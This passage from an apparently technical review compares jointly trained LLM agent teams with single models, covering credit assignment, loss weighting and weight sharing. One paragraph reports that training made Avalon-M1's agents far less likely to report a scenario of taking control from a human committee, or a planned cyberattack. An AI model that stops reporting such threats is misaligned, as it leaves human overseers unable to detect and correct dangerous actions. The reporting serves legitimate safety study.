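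After training, teams with up to eight specialists scored 3.6 percentage points higher on average than the same model working alone. They also produced much more text. To test how much the extra text mattered, the developers made a single agent keep working until it had written as many tokens as the team. The table gives the single agent's percentage scores on some of the 14 benchmarks compared.

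| Benchmark | Single agent | Team, up to eight specialists | Single agent, as many tokens as the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 |
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced (maths proofs) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web research) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (software) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 |
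| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Average of all 14 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 55.9 |

On the 11 benchmarks where the team beat the ordinary single agent, the single agent with the larger token budget achieved about four fifths of the team's gain. Choosing those 11 favours the team, because it leaves out the three where the team did worse. Over all 14, the team leads by only 0.4 points. The team's clearer benefit is speed, since the single agent took about three times as long to write the same amount of text.

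The results show that shared reward can be enough to train a useful team of up to nine agents, at least with large batches, a time limit and a penalty for hiring too few specialists. *Avalon-M1* doesn't compare its method with one that estimates each agent's contribution, so individual credit might have produced higher scores, or the same scores with fewer runs. The developers present the method as a baseline for such comparisons.

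The agents also helped each other more. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and specialists planned or offered to help teammates in about 60% of team runs near the end of training, up from 10% at the beginning. Shared reward can reinforce this behaviour because a reviewer is rewarded when its comments improve the team's result, whereas rewarding each agent for its own output might discourage it. But the developers didn't test how much reviewing or helping contributed to the higher scores.

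They also do not measure how many specialists contribute little. The amount of code written grows roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists write only about 2.3 times as much as one. Free-riding could explain part of this, but so could specialists reviewing code instead of writing it, or tasks that require only a certain amount of code. On open-ended tasks, which allow many different approaches, the exponent is 0.66 and eight specialists write almost four times as much as one.

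Training also made the agents less willing to report problems to people in two of three safety scenarios, although they almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. In a scenario where agents could take control from a human committee, they reported to an independent inspector in every run at training step 50, but in at most 7% of runs from step 100 onward. Reports of a planned cyberattack fell from 77% of runs to almost none. In the third scenario, which involved a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then largely recovered. The developers suggest that the agents may have stopped reporting because training never rewarded it, but their experiments don't isolate the cause. Without a model trained alone on the same tasks for comparison, it is also impossible to tell whether shared reward played a part.

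## Does training a team beat training one model?

Most experiments described so far compare a trained team with an untrained one, or with a team trained under a different credit rule. Neither comparison shows that training the roles together was worthwhile, because a model trained alone also improves and could then fill every role. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this alternative on three kinds of team.

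### Three teams and a model trained alone

In the first team, a generator answers a problem and an evaluator accepts the answer or sends it back with a critique. The generator gets up to three attempts on maths and two on code. In the second team, three voters answer independently and an aggregator picks or combines their answers. In the third, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers each write a solution, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

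Zeng and colleagues trained each team on maths and on code, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained every team both with a single adapter for all roles (shared weights) and with one adapter for each type of role (separate weights), so the three voters or workers always share an adapter. This makes 36 runs, each with one random seed. Every role received the team reward, normalised by role as in Dr. MAS. The scores below are the best each run reached within 300 training steps. Zeng and colleagues treat differences of less than about two points as ties.

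For comparison, they trained one model to answer alone with the same GRPO settings. They tested it giving a single answer, and also filling every role in each untrained team, so that it had the same structure as the trained team. Training compute was not equal, but the difference favoured the teams, since a run of the voting team produces four messages to learn from and a run of the single model produces one.

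| Task | Team | Model | Untrained team | Shared weights | Separate weights | Singly trained model in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Generator–evaluator | 0.6B | 11.3 | 29.5 | 39.5 | 32.8 |
| Maths | Generator–evaluator | 1.7B | 28.7 | 50.5 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Maths | Generator–evaluator | 4B | 48.2 | 65.8 | 75.2 | 71.9 |
| Maths | Voting | 0.6B | 11.7 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 32.1 |
| Maths | Voting | 1.7B | 31.2 | 46.5 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
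| Maths | Voting | 4B | 53.0 | 59.4 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| Maths | Orchestrator–workers | 0.6B | 13.0 | 31.6 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Maths | Orchestrator–workers | 1.7B | 32.1 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Maths | Orchestrator–workers | 4B | 54.8 | 69.6 | 67.9 | 76.1 |
| Code | Generator–evaluator | 0.6B | 6.5 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 11.3 |
| Code | Generator–evaluator | 1.7B | 12.0 | 16.2 | 22.7 | 19.6 |
| Code | Generator–evaluator | 4B | 25.5 | 38.1 | 30.3 | 39.3 |
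| Code | Voting | 0.6B | 6.9 | 11.7 | 13.1 | 12.5 |
| Code | Voting | 1.7B | 12.7 | 16.7 | 18.9 | 19.5 |
| Code | Voting | 4B | 26.6 | 29.7 | 32.2 | 35.8 |
| Code | Orchestrator–workers | 0.6B | 6.7 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.3 |
| Code | Orchestrator–workers | 1.7B | 15.0 | 19.0 | 21.8 | 21.7 |
| Code | Orchestrator–workers | 4B | 27.8 | 31.3 | 33.6 | 40.0 |

Training improved all 36 teams by 3 to 29 percentage points. But in the 24 runs with voting or worker teams, the largest lead over the model trained alone and used in the same roles was 1.6 points, and many of these teams were well behind it. The generator–evaluator team with separate weights led by 3 to 9 points in five of its six runs. With shared weights, its largest lead was 2.1 points.

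The exception is code with the 4-billion-parameter model, where the generator–evaluator team with separate weights scored 9 points lower than the control. This may be partly because its training run ended early. Its best score came at step 140, compared with step 230 for the shared-weights team and step 280 for the single model. When Zeng and colleagues compared the two teams at about the same point in training, the difference was within noise.

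The voting team was also less accurate on maths than a simpler system, in which the singly trained model answered each problem three times and a program took the most common answer. The simpler system scored 36.9%, 57.8% and 74.0% with the three model sizes, 6 to 8 points above the better voting team at each size. The trained aggregator had learned little more than to count votes, since its accuracy was within about half a point of a plurality vote with the two smaller models and 3 points above it with the largest. The team did worse because of its voters, whose own answers, averaged over the checkpoints tested, were 9.7 points less accurate than the singly trained model's on maths and 1.6 points less accurate on code.

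### What the generator and evaluator learn together

The generator–evaluator team's success on maths depends on a limit of 5,120 tokens per answer. After 220 training steps with the 4-billion-parameter model and separate weights, the generator had learned to finish its first attempt only when it was likely to be right. It hit the limit on 60% of first attempts, but 98% of those it finished were right, compared with 83% of the singly trained model's finished answers.

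The evaluator had learned to send unfinished attempts back. It accepted none of the more than 800 wrong attempts that had hit the limit, and the generator later solved 60% of those problems. This raised the team's accuracy from 40% after the first attempt to 75% at the end. But the evaluator rejected only one of the 11 wrong answers that were finished. Before training, it had rejected two thirds of such answers, along with a fifth of the correct ones, and the extra attempts had raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

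Leaving an attempt unfinished helps only if the evaluator sends it back, and sending it back helps only if the generator can complete it. Both roles could learn to work together this way from the team reward alone. A local reward for a correct first attempt would have discouraged the generator from leaving attempts unfinished.

However, the strategy mostly lets the generator reason for longer, and there are simpler ways to do that. Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that continues an answer only if it was cut off. They also gave the model trained alone either the same retries or one longer answer.

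| System on maths problems | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained generator and evaluator, separate weights | 39.5 | 57.6 | 75.2 |
| The same generator with the fixed rule | 34.3 | 60.4 | 74.9 |
| Singly trained model with the fixed rule | 33.3 | 55.9 | 73.3 |
| Singly trained model, one answer up to 5,120 tokens | 31.4 | 49.9 | 66.6 |
| Singly trained model, one answer up to 10,240 tokens | 33.8 | 57.4 | 74.6 |
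| Singly trained model, one answer up to 15,360 tokens | 34.6 | 56.4 | 76.3 |

With the two larger models, the fixed rule did about as well as the trained evaluator, and a single longer answer came within about a point of the team or beat it. The longer answer averaged about 4,000 tokens or fewer, while the team used about 7,500. Joint training did improve the generator at 1.7 billion parameters, where it beat the singly trained model by 4.5 points under the same rule.

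With the smallest model, the team still scored about 5 points higher than the longest single answer, using more than three times as many tokens. But the evaluator was acting as a second solver here. In 344 of the 408 cases where the team recovered from a wrong first attempt, the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did.

### Credit hidden in the loss

Roles that receive the same reward can still influence shared weights unequally. Zeng and colleagues' trainer, like many GRPO trainers, averages the loss over the tokens of each message and then over messages, so each token in a message of T tokens counts in proportion to 1/T. In the voting team with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the aggregator's messages averaged 163 tokens and the voters' averaged 2,241, so each of the aggregator's tokens counted almost 14 times as much as a voter's.

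A rough calculation shows what this does to the update. Suppose the gradients of single tokens are equally large and point in unrelated directions. Their sum then grows with √T, and their average shrinks with 1/√T. The relative sizes of the two roles' gradients are

aggregator: 1/√163 = 0.078,

three voters: √3/√2241 = 0.037.

The aggregator would supply 68% of the total by this calculation, although it writes only a quarter of the messages. Its measured share was higher, at 76% to 90%, and reached 91% to 96% with the 4-billion-parameter model. If every token counted equally, the same calculation would give the aggregator 13%, and its measured share under that rule was about a quarter or less.

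Avalon-M1's trainer avoids this distortion by giving every token the same weight, which also keeps the average update correct. Dividing each message's loss by its length biases the average update, for much the same reason that ReMA's 1/T weight on turns does. When each role has separate model weights, the imbalance between roles matters much less, because training on one role's short messages doesn't change the weights that generate another role's long ones. The optimiser, AdamW, also rescales each adapter's updates, so multiplying one role's loss by a constant has little effect.

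Zeng and colleagues tested the explanation by multiplying each role's loss by its average message length in the voting team with shared weights. With this scaling, the team took 136 training steps to reach 90% of the gain that both versions achieved, compared with 281 steps without it. The voters' own accuracy also rose, closing about half of their early gap to voters with separate weights. On code, where the aggregator and the voters write messages of similar length, the gradient shares were close to even from the start, and sharing weights made less difference except in the generator–evaluator team.

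### Shared or separate weights

Separate weights gave the higher peak in 16 of Zeng and colleagues' 18 pairs of runs, though some of the differences were within noise. Other experiments had more mixed results. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared one shared adapter with two separate ones for a searcher and a generator built on Qwen3-8B. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, perhaps because each role benefited from the other's data, but the separate adapters finished ahead.

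In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with AT-GRPO and a 1.7-billion-parameter model, agents with separate weights averaged 16.8% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 14.4% for agents that shared weights. On OlympiadBench maths problems, agents that shared weights did better, scoring 39.6% compared with 35.2%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the coder and tester need distinct skills, while both maths roles have to reason about the same problem and can learn from each other's data.

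*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a training framework for teams, also supports partial sharing, in which related roles use the same weights and other roles have their own. Zeng and colleagues' separate-weights voting team is an example of partial sharing, since its three voters share an adapter. Full separation allows the most specialisation but requires more memory and computation.

### Why parallel roles got worse

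With separate weights, the voting and worker teams that used the two larger models peaked on maths and then declined. The voting team with 4 billion parameters fell from 68.1% accuracy at step 100 to 54.9% at step 215. Accuracy on the training problems fell too, and at this size the decline began during the first pass through the data, so overfitting does not explain it.

The lost accuracy came from the voters and workers. In the voting team with 1.7 billion parameters, the entropy of the voters' predictions rose to 12 times its early value, while the aggregator's entropy did not rise. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. The share of the voters' answers that reached the token limit also rose, from 22% at step 130 to 47% at step 300.

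Zeng and colleagues attribute this partly to how often the trainer updates each adapter. In each training step, the trainer samples eight runs on each of 64 problems, splits each adapter's messages into batches of 512, and updates the adapter once per batch. The aggregator writes 512 messages, so its adapter is updated once. The three voters share an adapter and write 1,536 messages in total, so theirs is updated three times. The updates to the voters' adapter also pointed in more similar directions than random noise would produce.

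They varied one voting team, which had 1.7 billion parameters and worked on maths, to find out what the decline depends on. The table also includes the model trained alone.

| Version | Weight changes per training step, voters' adapter | Best accuracy (step) | Last accuracy (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 3 | 50.9 (190) | 40.7 (300) |
| Separate weights, each voter rewarded for its own answer | 3 | 56.0 (190) | 47.7 (275) |
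| One voter trained without a team, on as many answers | 3 | 50.2 (170) | 42.8 (300) |
| Separate weights, one larger batch per role | 1 | 60.9 (470) | 58.9 (500) |
| Shared weights | 4 | 48.6 (400) | 47.7 (450) |
| Shared weights, loss multiplied by message length | 4 | 49.2 (190) | 34.7 (300) |
| Model trained alone | 1 | 53.9 (390) | 53.4 (430) |

The voter trained without a team also declined, so the decline requires neither a team nor a shared reward. The number of weight changes can't be the whole cause, because the shared adapter changed four times per step and stayed stable except when the loss gave the voters a larger share of the update. A generator–evaluator team with separate weights also declined late in training, although it has no parallel roles.

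Putting all the voters' messages into one batch prevented the decline during the run. But after 500 training steps this adapter had been updated only 500 times, and the original voters peaked at 570 updates, so the decline may come later. Zeng and colleagues therefore describe the remedy as a delay. The original voters' three batches also differed in answer length, because the trainer sorts messages by length before splitting them. A single batch removes that difference too, so the experiment can't separate the effect of fewer updates from the effect of mixing lengths.

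This run weakens Zeng and colleagues' finding that joint training doesn't help voting teams, and suggests that the finding may depend on a batching choice. At step 300 the team scored 54.2%, which was 4 points more than the singly trained model in the same roles but less than the 57.8% that the plain vote over three answers achieved with a model from step 290. The team later reached 60.9%, but Zeng and colleagues do not report the vote for a single model trained as long.

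### Rewarding each voter for its own answer

The version that rewards each voter for its own answer directly tests individual credit. Under shared reward, a quarter of the rewarded voter answers on maths were wrong, and were rewarded only because the rest of the team got the problem right. In the third team, more than a third of the workers' rewarded answers were wrong. The individual reward removes this free-riding. It is also fairly safe, because a right answer from one voter can hardly hurt a team whose aggregator mostly counts votes.

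Individual credit raised the team's best score from 50.9% to 56.0%. The team also learned faster, scoring 52.5% at step 120, compared with 46.1% under shared reward. Each version ran only once, but the difference is larger than the noise Zeng and colleagues allow for.

It did not solve the other problems. The team still declined after step 190, and its voters still ended below the model trained alone when graded on their own answers. Even at its peak, the team scored slightly less than a plain vote over three answers from that model. This is not surprising, because a voter that works independently and learns only from its own answers is in effect training alone.

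Individual credit helped sooner than the larger batch did, with scores of 56.0% and 51.1% respectively at step 190. The larger batch helped more in the end because it let training continue. The two changes address different problems and might work well together, but the published controls don't include a run with both.

### Other comparisons with a single model

Zhao and colleagues found that training the roles together was essential on Plan-Path, the route-finding puzzle. When they trained the two roles of a 1.7-billion-parameter team separately, the roles solved 11% and 14.5% of the puzzles alone and 16% when combined. Roles trained jointly with AT-GRPO solved 96%, and swapping the two roles' weights reduced this to 6%. Ordinary GRPO on the team reached 82%, so most of the benefit did not depend on AT-GRPO's sampling method.

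In the jointly trained team, one role learned to write search programs, and the other learned to interpret the results and correct the list of moves. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' conclusion that joint training can help when roles respond to each other over several turns. Zhao and colleagues' main comparison is less informative because the single model had no tool-using role. Their teams reach 96% to 99.5% on long planning tasks and single models reach 14% to 47%, but with 8 billion parameters even the untrained team solved 71% of the Plan-Path puzzles, compared with 47% for the trained single model.

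*MAS-OPD* compares single models and teams on six coding and maths benchmarks, with five training runs for each trained method. With Qwen3-4B, GRPO raised the single model's average score by 2.8 points to 26.9%, and the team's by 5.1 points to 34.3%. But the untrained team already averaged 29.2%, more than the trained single model. Giving the single model several turns lowered its scores. The comparison does not include the trained single model in the team's roles, the control that removed most of the advantage in Zeng and colleagues' study.

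Untrained teams also have less of an advantage over a single model when it can use as much computation as they do. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) kept the models' weights fixed, improved their prompts through automated search, and allowed both systems the same number of model calls. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time, only 1.5 percentage points more than the single agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In Avalon-M1's comparison at equal token use, the trained team also performed almost the same as a single agent.

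Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal numbers of thinking tokens on questions that require connecting several facts. Single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the text its writer had read, so an agent that reads everything and uses it perfectly loses nothing by working alone. Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly or when the team uses more compute.

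*PACE* (2026) breaks these results down by budget. With 100 thinking tokens, which cut both systems' reasoning short, teams that debated their answers led by 7.7 points. Single agents led by 1.2 points with 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points with 1,000 to 10,000. Teams therefore had an advantage only when there were too few tokens to finish reasoning. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues' generator and evaluator gained most of their lead by continuing answers that had hit the token limit.
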